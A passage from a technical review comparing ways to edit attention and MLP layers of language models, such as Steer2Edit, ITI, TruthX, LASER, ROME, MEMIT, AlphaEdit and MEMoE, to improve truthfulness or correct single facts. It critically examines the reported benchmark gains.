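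The largest improvement was in a narrower behaviour, correcting false claims in questions. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, ranked neurons by how much they changed between prompts with correct and incorrect premises and how strongly their value vectors favoured "No" over "Yes". They tested ten of these neurons on 200 prompts with false premises from TruthfulQA. In Qwen3.5-2B, silencing them reduced the correction rate from 51.5% to zero, and doubling them raised it to 88%. In Qwen3-4B, doubling raised the rate from 49% to 63%. Amplifying them fivefold made the text less coherent.

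The neurons seem to affect whether the model objects to a claim, rather than the facts it has stored. After silencing, the 2B model agreed that London was the capital of France, then added that the capital of France was Paris. When the researchers challenged the model's own correct answers, it gave in on 11 of 30 questions, and silencing 20 neurons stopped this. The tendency to object therefore improves accuracy when the user is wrong, but reduces it when the model's original answer was right. Since every TruthfulQA prompt in the test contained a false premise, a model that always said "No" would also have scored perfectly. Testing the amplified model on true premises would show whether it does this. Silencing 200 neurons that responded to a change in the subject of a factual question changed at most one of 16 answers, so those neurons were not useful targets.

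### Choosing the change for each input

A fixed multiplier applies the same change to every question, but Liu and colleagues found in their study of value vectors that a truth-related neuron's normal activation varies between questions. In *LLM-CAS*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a system to choose a temporary change for each input. One component selects a broad group of neurons, and a second sets the type of change (silencing, scaling or adding noise) and its strength. A learned mask narrows the group to the neurons that matter most for the current input. Reinforcement learning rewards changes that lead to the right option on multiple-choice tasks, or that reduce hallucination while keeping answers relevant and fluent, as judged by another language model.

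The table compares LLM-CAS on Llama-2-7B-Chat with CAA, which adds a fixed steering vector, and SADI, which adapts its vector to the input.

| | Unedited | CAA | SADI | LLM-CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, exact match | 41.60 | 43.20 | 43.50 | 44.31 |
| TruthfulQA, true | 66.83 | 71.60 | 74.54 | 75.12 |
| TruthfulQA, informative | 99.51 | 83.84 | 93.51 | 94.22 |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 33.41 | 34.03 | 34.88 | 35.47 |
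| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 51.07 | 52.76 | 52.50 | 51.45 |

The 2.7-point gain on TriviaQA is more convincing than the TruthfulQA gains, because declining to answer cannot raise an exact-match score. On TruthfulQA, truthfulness rose by 8.3 points, but informativeness fell by 5.3. Zhang and colleagues multiply the two rates for a combined score, which rose from 66.5 to 70.8. This product equals the share of answers that are both truthful and informative only if the rates are independent, but uninformative answers such as "I have no comment" are nearly always truthful. If all uninformative answers were truthful, that share rose by only 3.0 points, from 66.3% to 69.3%. LLM-CAS beat the simpler SADI by less than a point on most measures and did worse on MC2.

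A control with random neurons supports LLM-CAS's choice of which neurons to edit, at least on four other multiple-choice tasks. Average accuracy was 68.8% for the unedited model, 73.7% with LLM-CAS, and 68.8% when a random mask replaced the learned one. On the task of choosing the right ending to a story, however, random masks still produced almost half of the 11-point gain. The control did not include TriviaQA or TruthfulQA. Zhang and colleagues also do not restrict the neurons to MLP layers, so the results are only indirect evidence about editing those layers. When they split TruthfulQA by type of hallucination, the gains were substantial on cultural questions and modest on factual ones.

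## Rewriting MLP weights, and whether attention is the better place

Silencing a neuron removes its whole contribution, including the parts unrelated to truth. Rewriting its weights can be more selective. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) changes only the part of a neuron's output that lies along a "truthful" direction. It treats attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer, in the same way, which allows a comparison between the two kinds of layer. Editing attention heads worked better for truthfulness. Results from older methods are more mixed, and none of them settles which kind of layer is better to edit.

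### How Steer2Edit computes an edit

The method needs a steering vector for each attention and MLP layer. Sun and colleagues collected 408 of a model's own answers to TruthfulQA questions and had another model, QwQ-32B, label each one truthful or hallucinated. They averaged each layer's output over the tokens of an answer, then over all answers with the same label. A layer's steering vector v is its truthful average minus its hallucinated average.

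Instead of adding v to the activations, Steer2Edit uses it to work out a permanent change to the output matrix of each attention head and to the value vector of each MLP neuron. If W is the component's matrix and h its input, the component outputs Wh, and the edit adds

ΔW = λukᵀ

This is a rank-one update, meaning that the output can only move along one direction, u, by an amount λ(k · h). Sun and colleagues derive the three parts in turn:

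1. The direction u is v̂, the steering vector scaled to length 1. Any other choice would also change the output in directions unrelated to v.
2. The vector k determines which inputs trigger the change. The product v · Wh measures how far the component already pushes along v for a given input, and the change follows this quantity most closely when k = Wᵀv / ‖Wᵀv‖.
3. The strength λ depends on an importance score, g = cos(v, Wμ), where μ is the component's average input. The score is positive if the average output points along v and negative if it points against it.

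To get from g to λ, they maximise the sum over all components of

gλ − ρ(α|λ| + (1 − α)λ²/2)

The first term rewards edits to components with high scores, and the rest is an elastic-net penalty. For a positive λ, setting the derivative to zero gives λ = (g − ρα) / (ρ(1 − α)), which is valid only if g is above ρα. The negative case is the mirror image, so the full rule is

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

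Components whose score is between −ρα and ρα don't change. A higher ρ means fewer and smaller edits, so it works as a penalty, although Sun and colleagues call it a budget. Attention and MLP layers have separate values of ρ, chosen by a small grid search on held-out data. The method needs no gradient training.

### What happens to a single neuron

For an MLP neuron, W is just the value vector w, and the input is the activation a, a single number. The vector k then reduces to a sign, +1 if w points along v and −1 if it points against it. The score becomes g = sign(μ) × cos(v, w), where μ is the neuron's mean activation. The sign of λ is therefore the sign of μ times the sign of w · v, and multiplying by k cancels the second of these:

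Δw = λkv̂ = sign(μ) × |λ| × v̂

Every edited neuron thus gains a multiple of the same unit vector, with the sign of its mean activation. Take v̂ = (1, 0), ρ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, which puts the threshold at 0.4:

| Value vector | Mean activation | g | λ | New value vector | Mean push along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | (1.1, 0.8) | 0.30 → 0.55 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 | (−0.1, 0.8) | −0.30 → −0.05 |
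| (0.6, 0.8) | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 | (0.1, 0.8) | −0.30 → −0.05 |
| (0.28, 0.96) | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0 | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.14 → 0.14 |

The first neuron already pushed towards the truthful direction and now pushes harder. The second and third pushed against it and now barely do. The fourth is below the threshold. With a weaker penalty, a neuron that pushed against the truthful direction can end up pushing towards it. At ρ = 0.4, the second neuron's λ would be −2 and its new value vector would be (1.4, 0.8), which pushes towards v more strongly than the old one pushed against it.

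Together, the edited neurons in a layer change its output by v̂ × (sign(μ₁)|λ₁|a₁ + sign(μ₂)|λ₂|a₂ + …). This is ordinary steering along v̂, with a strength that varies from token to token. A neuron steers the wrong way whenever its activation has the opposite sign to its mean, as can happen in gated MLP layers, where activations can take either sign. The formula also ignores the size of the mean activation, so a neuron with a mean of 0.001 gets the same edit as one with a mean of 1, although the sign of the smaller mean could easily be noise. Attention heads are less exposed to this problem because their average input is a whole vector, so g depends on more than a sign.

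### Results on TruthfulQA

Sun and colleagues measured how often a model gave the truthful answer a higher probability than a plausible false one. Editing LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct raised that share from 40.3% to 53.1%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 409 questions, so the gain would be about 52 questions, far more than chance would explain. Average accuracy on three unrelated tests of mathematics, programming and common sense fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. The edited Gemma-2-2B-IT scored 57.0% on TruthfulQA and 44.4% on the unrelated tests. At matched performance on those tests, Steer2Edit was on average 9.8% more truthful than the best of three steering methods.

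Only the LLaMA-3 result involves MLP layers. On Gemma, MLP edits made a negligible difference in the first round of the search, so Sun and colleagues left them out.

The gain does not depend entirely on QwQ-32B's labels. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 83.8% of them, and steering vectors built from Claude's labels raised the LLaMA-3 score to 50.6%. Average accuracy on the other tests was 66.3%, slightly above the original.

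A bigger worry is that a damaged model can score well on TruthfulQA. When Sun and colleagues removed the part of the penalty that keeps edits sparse, the resulting LLaMA-3 model was plainly broken, getting 0% on all three unrelated tests. Yet it scored 58.0% on TruthfulQA, higher than the full method. Choosing between two answers at random would give 50%, and the unedited model scored below that, so an edit that only made the model's choices more random would raise its score. This is unlikely to entirely explain the full method's gains, because the model it produces still works, and its score on a second factuality test, Expert-FACTOR, rose from 41.5% to 54.2%. Judging answers that the model writes itself would be a better check.

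### Comparisons with other ways of editing

AlphaEdit is a method for replacing single facts while protecting other behaviour. Sun and colleagues adapted it to truthfulness, but it barely changed LLaMA-3's score, which went from 40.3% to 39.9%. AlphaEdit changed only the down-projection of one MLP layer, about a third of the way up the model, while Steer2Edit could edit every layer. The result is therefore evidence against this adaptation of AlphaEdit, but only weak evidence against MLP edits in general.

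Sun and colleagues also trained models on the truthful answers. Updating all the weights made the models modestly more truthful but noticeably damaged their other abilities. LoRA, which trains low-rank additions to the weight matrices, had almost no effect at rank one, even when applied to both the attention and MLP matrices. These results may be due to the training objective, which had the models imitate truthful answers without contrasting them with false ones.

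The comparison with ITI, the older attention-head method, covers refusal of harmful requests, not truthfulness. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, Steer2Edit refused 88.2% of these requests and averaged 28.0% accuracy on other tasks, while a representative ITI setting reached 70.5% and 27.2%. The same comparison includes AUSteer, which amplifies individual attention or MLP units. To represent its trade-off, Sun and colleagues chose a setting with 100 MLP units, which had a refusal rate of 77.2% and an accuracy of 30.2%. AUSteer's safest setting, with 2,000 attention units, refused 87.5% of requests but cut accuracy to 16.0%. So MLP units can be useful to another method even for refusal, which Steer2Edit controls mainly through attention.

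### Attention edits against MLP edits

Sun and colleagues compared attention and MLP layers by editing one kind at a time, holding α fixed and varying ρ. In both models, attention edits raised truthfulness substantially more than MLP edits at similar performance on other tasks, and MLP edits alone never matched that trade-off. They plot these results but don't give a number for the gap.

This is the most direct evidence that attention is the better place to edit for truthfulness. But the method may favour attention because it divides an attention layer into far fewer components than an MLP layer. In LLaMA-3-8B, each attention layer has 32 heads and each MLP layer has 14,336 neurons. Suppose that a steering vector is the sum of n contributions, equal in size and at right angles to each other, and that each component's average output points the same way as its contribution. Each component's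 score is then 1/√n, which is 0.18 for 32 heads but 0.03 for 1,000 neurons. A threshold of 0.06 would keep all the heads and none of the neurons, although both groups account for their steering vector completely.

The final settings add to the difference. For LLaMA-3, the refined search covered ρ from 0.10 to 0.14 for attention and from 0.30 to 0.50 for MLP layers. With α = 0.5 and a score of 0.3, a head would get λ = 4 at ρ = 0.12, and a neuron would get λ = 0.5 at ρ = 0.40. The search narrowed to these ranges because they worked, so the gap partly reflects a real advantage for attention. But the best combined edit gives little evidence about what MLP layers could do with an edit of equal size.

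Steer2Edit can, however, find useful MLP edits. When Sun and colleagues used it to shorten the reasoning of two other models, edits spread over many MLP neurons produced most of the reduction, and attention edits achieved little. A general bias against MLP layers would not produce that result, but the method could still miss behaviours that depend on many neurons with small scores.

### Earlier methods that edit attention

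Attention heads became a common target with *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI). Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a probe on each of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads to tell true answers from false ones, and the best probe was right 83.3% of the time. They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, at every token, shifted each selected head's output along the difference between its average activations for true and false answers. The shift does not depend on the input, so it can be stored as a constant bias vector in each layer.

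ITI raised the product of truthfulness and informativeness from 30.5% to 43.5% when it used 5% of TruthfulQA to find the heads and directions. Multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%. When fitted on half of the questions, ITI doubled the product for Alpaca, an instruction-trained version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

Li, Patel and colleagues chose attention heads because they wanted a finer-grained edit than earlier methods made by changing the whole residual stream after an MLP layer. Their ablations compare only ways of selecting positions within attention, so ITI's success is no evidence that MLP edits would have worked less well. Later work has treated the choice of attention as more settled. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025) cites several studies that favour editing attention over changing the hidden state directly.

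### Methods that edit both kinds of layer

Zhang, Yu and Feng (2024) objected in *TruthX* that editing only attention leaves out the MLP layers, which are usually thought to store knowledge. TruthX trains an autoencoder on the outputs of both attention and MLP layers. The autoencoder compresses each output into two parts, one for meaning and one for truthfulness, and then rebuilds the output from them. In the truthfulness part, training pulls true answers together and pushes false ones away, and δ is the vector from the average false answer to the average true one. To edit an output x, TruthX rebuilds it once with δ added to the truthfulness part and once with δ subtracted, then adds a multiple of the difference to x. The change can therefore vary with the input, unlike ITI's.

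TruthX edits the 10 layers where truthfulness is easiest to detect, out of 64 in Llama-2-7B-Chat (32 attention and 32 MLP). It raised the product of truthfulness and informativeness from 31.9% to 65.5%, and MC1 from 34.6% to 54.2%. These are among the largest gains from any method in this area, but no single edited model achieved both, because the edit was 4.5 times as strong for the multiple-choice test. The gains depended on the edit direction δ, since reversing it lowered MC1 to 15.5% and random directions left MC1 at about 35%.

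Zhang, Yu and Feng also edited one layer at a time. Among both attention and MLP layers, the middle ones gave the largest gains, and truthfulness was about equally readable in the outputs of both kinds. This is only limited support for editing MLP layers, because most of the gain came from editing several layers together. The generation score was 35.7% with one edited layer, 62.7% with five and 65.5% with ten. Comparing ten edited attention layers with ten edited MLP layers would show how much each kind contributes.

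*Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces another way to choose the directions. The method projects activations onto directions that vary strongly with truthful examples and weakly with hallucinated ones. Qiu and colleagues tested it for truthfulness and bias on six open-weight models and reported better results than competing methods, with limited harm to other abilities. These overall results don't show whether attention or MLP layers are the better place to edit.

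### Methods that edit MLP layers

The best direct evidence for MLP layers comes from a much cruder edit. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, simplified one weight matrix at a time and left the others alone. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … run from largest to smallest. Their method, LASER, keeps the first few parts and deletes the rest.

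Sharma and colleagues tried this on every type of matrix in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and measured its loss on CounterFact, the set of simple factual statements. Simplifying the attention matrices, even drastically, didn't harm the model but helped little. Simplifying MLP matrices in the early layers made the model worse, but simplifying those in the later layers often made it much better. The best single edit kept only 1% of the rank of the last MLP layer's input matrix and raised accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%. In Llama-2-7B, the best MLP edit raised accuracy less, from 35.6% to 37.6%.

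Most of the facts GPT-J recovered were rare in its training data. Before the edit, it often answered these questions with common words such as "the". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the small parts of the matrix, the model produced either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language when asked for someone's mother tongue. They suggest that the small parts interfere with a correct answer that the large parts already contain. This resembles the finding in *Darkness Visible* that silencing certain neurons makes factual answers more likely.

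LASER's TruthfulQA result is much less convincing. Sharma and colleagues turned the benchmark into 5,882 separate answers for the model to label true or false, and Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 56.2%. TruthfulQA has on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, so a model that labelled every answer false would also score 4.1/7.3, or 56.2%. RoBERTa, another model in the study, scored 56.2% both before and after its edit. The edited Llama 2 may just be labelling every answer false. Its loss also worsened from 0.95 to 1.04, which fits this explanation.

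Shen and Huang (2025), in *LLM Braces*, used training to adjust the neurons' contributions. To each activation, their method adds a relevance score that measures how well the neuron's value vector matches the layer's input:

aⱼ + g(Rvⱼ · Rh)/√r

Here R is a trained matrix that shortens both vectors to r numbers, and g is a trained gate between 0 and 1, unrelated to the importance score in Steer2Edit. Although this looks like a separate decision for each neuron, the added terms sum to

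(g/√r) W_down W_downᵀ RᵀR h

This is a fixed linear function of h with rank at most r. LLM Braces is therefore equivalent to adding a small linear unit beside each MLP layer. IMAE adds a unit in the same position, but its unit is nonlinear and trained on falsehoods.

After training on 15,000 general instructions with r = 16, Llama-2-7B scored 26.9% on TruthfulQA's MC1 with Shen and Huang's method and 25.2% with LoRA. Llama-3-8B scored 28.3% and 27.4% respectively, but at r = 32 LoRA was ahead, 29.6% to 28.5%. Shen and Huang compare the methods only with each other on this test, so the scores don't show whether either made the original models more truthful. Replacing the relevance scores with freely trained numbers lowered Llama-2-7B's average across all the zero-shot tests from 32.5% to 30.6%, but Shen and Huang don't report the effect on TruthfulQA separately.

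The table sets the main results side by side. The rows use different measures, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| | Part edited | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | 48 attention heads | LLaMA-7B | True × informative | 30.5 | 43.5 |
| TruthX | 10 attention or MLP layers | Llama-2-7B-Chat | True × informative | 31.9 | 65.5 |
| LASER | One MLP matrix | Llama-2-7B | True/false labels | 50.5 | 56.2 |
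| LLM Braces | All MLP layers | Llama-2-7B | MC1 | 25.2 (LoRA) | 26.9 |
| Steer2Edit | Heads and neurons | LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | Truthful answer preferred | 40.3 | 53.1 |

### A successful edit does not show where truth is stored

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used ITI to test whether results like these show that truthfulness is located where an edit works best. They edited 16 heads in Alpaca-7B. With ITI's own shifts, editing the heads with the best probes worked far better than editing random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. This looks like strong evidence that the heads with the best probes are special.

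Wang and Veitch then replaced ITI's shifts with trained ones. For each set of heads, they trained a rank-one update to widen the gap between the probabilities of true and false answers, up to a limit. The trained edits greatly outperformed ITI, and 16 random heads now did about as well as the 16 selected ones, which kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores. Both sets came close to the result of training the attention output matrices in every layer. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found 5 that each matched that result, though none of the 5 had an accurate probe.

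So ITI's original advantage came from the way it computed the shifts, which suited some heads better than others. The same could be true of Steer2Edit's comparison between attention and MLP layers, because the formula it uses to compute the edits may suit heads better than neurons. Wang and Veitch did not train edits to MLP layers, so it is unknown whether these would also match edits to attention heads.

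Their result also suggests that rank-one updates can work well, despite Sun and colleagues' failure with rank-one LoRA. The successful update changed only attention, and its training contrasted true answers with false ones. This training objective is the most likely reason for the different outcomes, but the two teams also used different models and different amounts of data.

### Weighing the two

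Attention edits currently have the better record on TruthfulQA. Attention did better in both models in Steer2Edit's direct comparison, and ITI improved freely written answers without changing MLP weights. The evidence for MLP layers is stronger for recalling specific facts, where LASER found gains from changing MLP layers and little from changing attention. These findings are compatible because the benchmarks test different abilities. TruthfulQA mostly tests whether a model prefers a true answer to a popular myth, while CounterFact tests whether it can retrieve a fact. Attention could matter more for rejecting myths, and MLP layers for retrieving facts. This explanation is a guess that fits two studies, one of which used a model from 2021.

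An edit to attention can also work through the MLP layers. In most of these models, each block adds its attention output to the residual stream before the stream enters the block's MLP layer. Shifting a head's output can therefore change which MLP neurons become active and which facts they contribute. Freezing the MLP activations at their original values during an attention edit would show how much of the effect depends on changes in those activations.

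Published scores can't settle whether attention is the better place to edit, partly because the reported baselines differ. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) ext終ds ITI with several directions per head and a strength that depends on how truthful the current activation looks. This method, which edits only attention, brought Llama-2-7B-Chat to 65.5% on truthfulness times informativeness, the same as TruthX. But Wang, Jiao and colleagues measured 48.6% for the unedited model, while Zhang, Yu and Feng measured 31.9%. On MC1, where the baselines agree to within a point, the attention-only method reached 36.7% and TruthX 54.2%. Editing MLP layers as well therefore appears to help a great deal on MC1 and not at all on truthfulness times informativeness, but the two methods also differ in many other ways.

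A fair comparison of MLP and attention edits would use the same model, question split, judge and training objective for both. Matching the size of the edits is harder. In Llama-2-7B, a rank-one update has 8,192 parameters in an attention output matrix but 15,104 in an MLP down-projection, so equal rank gives the MLP layer almost twice as many. A better approach would be to match the edits by their side effects, such as how far they shift the model's predictions on ordinary text, and to compare truthfulness at several levels of that shift. The search would also need to try the same number of settings for each kind of layer, and each kind would need random components as a control. With the method of Wang and Veitch, most of this would require only moving their trained update from the attention output matrix to the down-projection.

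## Correcting single facts with edited weights or added experts

The edits described so far aim to make a model more truthful across many questions, while single-fact editing corrects specific errors. Someone identifies an error, supplies the right answer, and changes the model to give that answer. Because the answer comes from outside the model, the edit can add a fact the model never learned. But correcting one fact, such as the name of a company's chief scientist, does not fix unrelated errors, such as myths about broken mirrors.

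An edit counts as successful here if the model gives the new answer, whether or not that answer is true. CounterFact, a standard test, pairs each true statement with a deliberately false replacement, so a model edited to score perfectly on it has become less truthful. Most of the evidence below therefore shows how well researchers can change a model's answers, and only some of it concerns correcting real errors.

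### Treating an MLP matrix as a memory

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts. They gave it 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored parts of the original computation one at a time. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

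Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), therefore changes the down-projection W of one middle MLP layer. It treats the whole matrix as a memory, in which the vector of all neuron activations is a key k and the layer's output Wk is the value stored under it. An edit takes three steps:

1. **Find the key.** Meng and colleagues put short random texts before the subject's name, record the activations at the name's last token, and average them to get k\*.
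2. **Find the value.** They search for an output vector v\* that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the layer's normal output at that token. A second term in the search keeps the model's predictions for "[subject] is a" close to the original ones.
3. **Solve for the update.** The new matrix must return v\* for k\* and disturb other keys as little as possible.

The solution is

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

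where C = KKᵀ and the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. C is large in directions that many keys share, so its inverse steers the update away from them.

ROME inserts one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced its successor, MEMIT, which inserts many facts together and can handle about 100 times as many as earlier methods. MEMIT spreads each change over several layers. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains that each layer adds the remaining gap between the hidden state and its target, divided by the number of layers left to edit. With five layers, the first would close a fifth of the gap, the second a quarter of what remains, and so on. Within each layer, MEMIT solves a least-squares problem to balance the new facts against those already stored.

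A stored association works in only one direction. After storing "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple", MEMIT needs a separate edit to store "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook".

### Keeping other facts in place

ROME and MEMIT limit the damage to other facts but do not prevent it, and the damage grows with each edit. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time, using 2,000 CounterFact examples, and found that answers about neighbouring facts got steadily worse. Later edits also undid some earlier ones, though only about a third as many as with ROME.

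Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to rule out this damage by restricting the update. They take K₀, the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, and find the directions in which these keys have almost no component. A projection matrix P keeps only the part of an update that lies in those directions, so that

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The layer's output for every reference key then stays the same, however large the update Δ is. If K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, Kₚ the keys of earlier edits, and R the differences between the desired and current values, the final update is

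AlphaEdit: R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

For comparison, the MEMIT update is

MEMIT: R K₁ᵀ (KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT treats damage to the reference facts as a cost to weigh against the new facts, while AlphaEdit forbids it.

A two-neuron example shows where the disturbance goes instead. Suppose the edited subject has the key (1, 1), and the reference sample contains four keys at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1). The table shows how much of the correction each edit adds to the output for a given key. The AlphaEdit column is calculated with the rarer direction, (0, 1), treated as empty and without the penalty on large updates (the I in the formula).

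| Key | No protection (C left out) | ROME | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited subject (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Common key (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Rare key (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Protecting common keys more strongly makes an edit disturb rare keys more. A fact outside the reference sample has no guarantee of protection, and if its key resembles the edited subject's key, a protected edit can change that fact more than an unprotected edit would.

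The guarantee is also approximate, because real keys leave no direction completely empty. Fang and colleagues treat a direction as empty if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is below 0.01. Their results on Llama-3-8B after 2,000 CounterFact edits show both the method's benefit and its limits. Efficacy is how often the model prefers the new answer to the old one, generalisation is how often it does so when the prompt is reworded, and specificity is how often it still prefers the right answer for similar subjects.

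| | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit is far better than the older methods on every measure, but specificity still fell by almost 22 points.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely reproduced AlphaEdit's scores on the original models. When they made up to 10,000 edits, performance held until about 3,000 and declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also weakened general abilities and refusals. Suresh and Hariharan point out that AlphaEdit computes its empty directions once, from a fixed sample. Later edits have to share those directions, which could explain the decline. Results on newer models were uneven. In Llama-3.2-1B, 2,000 edits reached 91.7% efficacy but lowered specificity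 from 85.1% to 60.0%.

### Adding a unit for each correction

The alternative is to leave the original weights unchanged and store corrections in added components, as IMAE does with its learned falsehoods. This requires a rule for when to use those components.

GRACE, a method from 2023, keeps a codebook in which each entry pairs the activation that a corrected input produced at one layer with a replacement value. If a new input's activation is close enough to a stored one, GRACE uses the replacement value paired with it. Otherwise, the layer works as before.

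In *Scalable Model Editing via Customized Expert Networks*, Yao, He and colleagues (2024) train a separate copy of one layer's down-projection, called an expert, for every correction. Each expert has an indexing neuron that maps the layer's hidden activations at the last input token to a number between 0 and 1. If the highest of these numbers exceeds a threshold, the matching expert replaces the original down-projection. Otherwise, the layer uses its original weights.

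Yao and colleagues train each indexing neuron to respond to its own correction and not to earlier ones. Their loss includes no ordinary questions as negative examples, so it doesn't directly train the neurons to stay inactive on unrelated text. Each correction also adds an expert the size of a down-projection, which has about 45 million weights in Llama-2-7B. At that size, 1,000 corrections would add 45 billion weights, nearly seven times as many as the whole model has.

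Wang and Li (2024), in *MEMoE*, share a few experts among many corrections. They add the experts in parallel to one MLP layer and train a router, a small component that decides which experts process each token. The output is

W₀x + λ(G₁W₁x + G₂W₂x + …)

where W₀ is the frozen original, W₁, W₂, … are the experts, and the router sets the weights G, most of them to zero. Besides the token's own vector, the router receives the embedding of a named entity from the input, which Wang and Li call a knowledge anchor. Two wordings of a question about the United States should then reach the same expert. Unlike the threshold in Yao and colleagues' method, this formula has no setting that turns all the experts off, so unrelated answers stay the same only if the experts contribute little to them.

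Wang and Li compared the methods on ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, using Llama-2-7B. In one test they made 30 edits at a time and reset the model after each batch. In the other they made 1,000 edits in batches of 10 without resetting it. Locality is the share of unrelated answers that stay the same.

| | Edits at a time | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 30, then reset | 94.5 | 38.2 | 99.9 |
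| MEMoE | 30, then reset | 100.0 | 90.3 | 100.0 |
| MEMIT | 30, then reset | 24.0 | 40.0 | 17.0 |
| GRACE | 1,000 in total | 89.7 | 0.1 | 98.3 |
| MEMoE | 1,000 in total | 69.5 | 42.6 | 99.7 |
| MEMIT | 1,000 in total | 12.3 | 30.0 | 15.4 |

After 1,000 edits, GRACE still gave the new answer to the original questions but almost never to reworded ones, because its distance rule had in effect memorised the wording. MEMoE did better on reworded questions, but it too lost more than half of its generalisation. MEMIT's scores are surprisingly low for a method built to make thousands of edits, so Wang and Li may not have tuned it well for this model.

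IMAE's gate estimates whether a token carries factual content. GRACE's distance rule and Yao and colleagues' indexing neurons instead detect whether an input matches a stored correction, and MEMoE's router selects the experts most likely to hold that correction. After an edit corrects a model's answer about Australia's capital, an indexing neuron should respond to questions about that capital and ignore questions about Canada's, while IMAE's gate should open for both.

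Mistakes also have different consequences. If an indexing neuron activates on the wrong question, the model uses weights trained to give a different answer, and if it fails to activate on the right one, the original error remains. When IMAE's gate opens by mistake, the unit only shifts the probabilities of an ordinary word.

### Tests on errors that models really make

Many tests of knowledge editing don't check whether the model was wrong before the edit. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the unedited Llama-2-7B already answered 37–61% of the questions correctly on three common tests. They built HalluEditBench from verified errors, using Wikidata facts to collect between 12,600 and 14,400 wrong answers from each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then tested edits on about 2,000 of these per model. Because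 the edits replace wrong answers with true ones, the results are direct evidence of how well editing corrects errors.

On the older tests, ROME, MEMIT and FT-M (ordinary training restricted to one MLP layer) all scored about 95–100% on Llama-2-7B. On HalluEditBench, FT-M corrected only about 60% of the errors in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and MEMIT's score fell by a similar amount. GRACE corrected the most, followed by a method that just states the right answer in the prompt.

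Easy questions cannot fully explain the earlier scores, because FT-M scored essentially 100% on the older tests and so must also have fixed the questions that the model got wrong. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) offers another explanation, that earlier tests leaked the answer. In teacher forcing, the evaluator feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks its prediction of each next token. If the answer is "Jakub Pachocki", the model gets credit for predicting "Pachocki" after seeing "Jakub", even if it would have started with another name. The test also stops the output at the correct answer's length. Under more realistic conditions, single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports.

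Edits generalised even less well on HalluEditBench, where Huang and colleagues tested each corrected fact with other kinds of question, such as reworded, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed ones. Every method except the prompt improved these answers only slightly or made them worse. GRACE, the best method on the original questions, scored below the unedited model on every one of these question types. Most edits also lowered accuracy on questions that needed the corrected fact as one step in the reasoning, such as where a company's chief scientist was born.

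Locality was also poor. After correcting a fact, such as the name of OpenAI's chief scientist, Huang and colleagues asked about another attribute of the same subject, such as who runs OpenAI. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, every method except FT-M and the prompt left fewer than 40% of these answers unchanged. FT-M left about 80% unchanged on Mistral-7B. The measure overstates the harm somewhat, because it also penalises a change from a wrong answer to a right one.

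ROME's choice of key may explain part of this. In a left-to-right transformer, the activations at a subject's last token cannot depend on later words, and ROME averages the key over random preceding texts. The key therefore identifies OpenAI but not the question about OpenAI, so the layer returns the new value whatever is asked. The term that preserves predictions for "OpenAI is a" protects only a small part of the model's information about the company.

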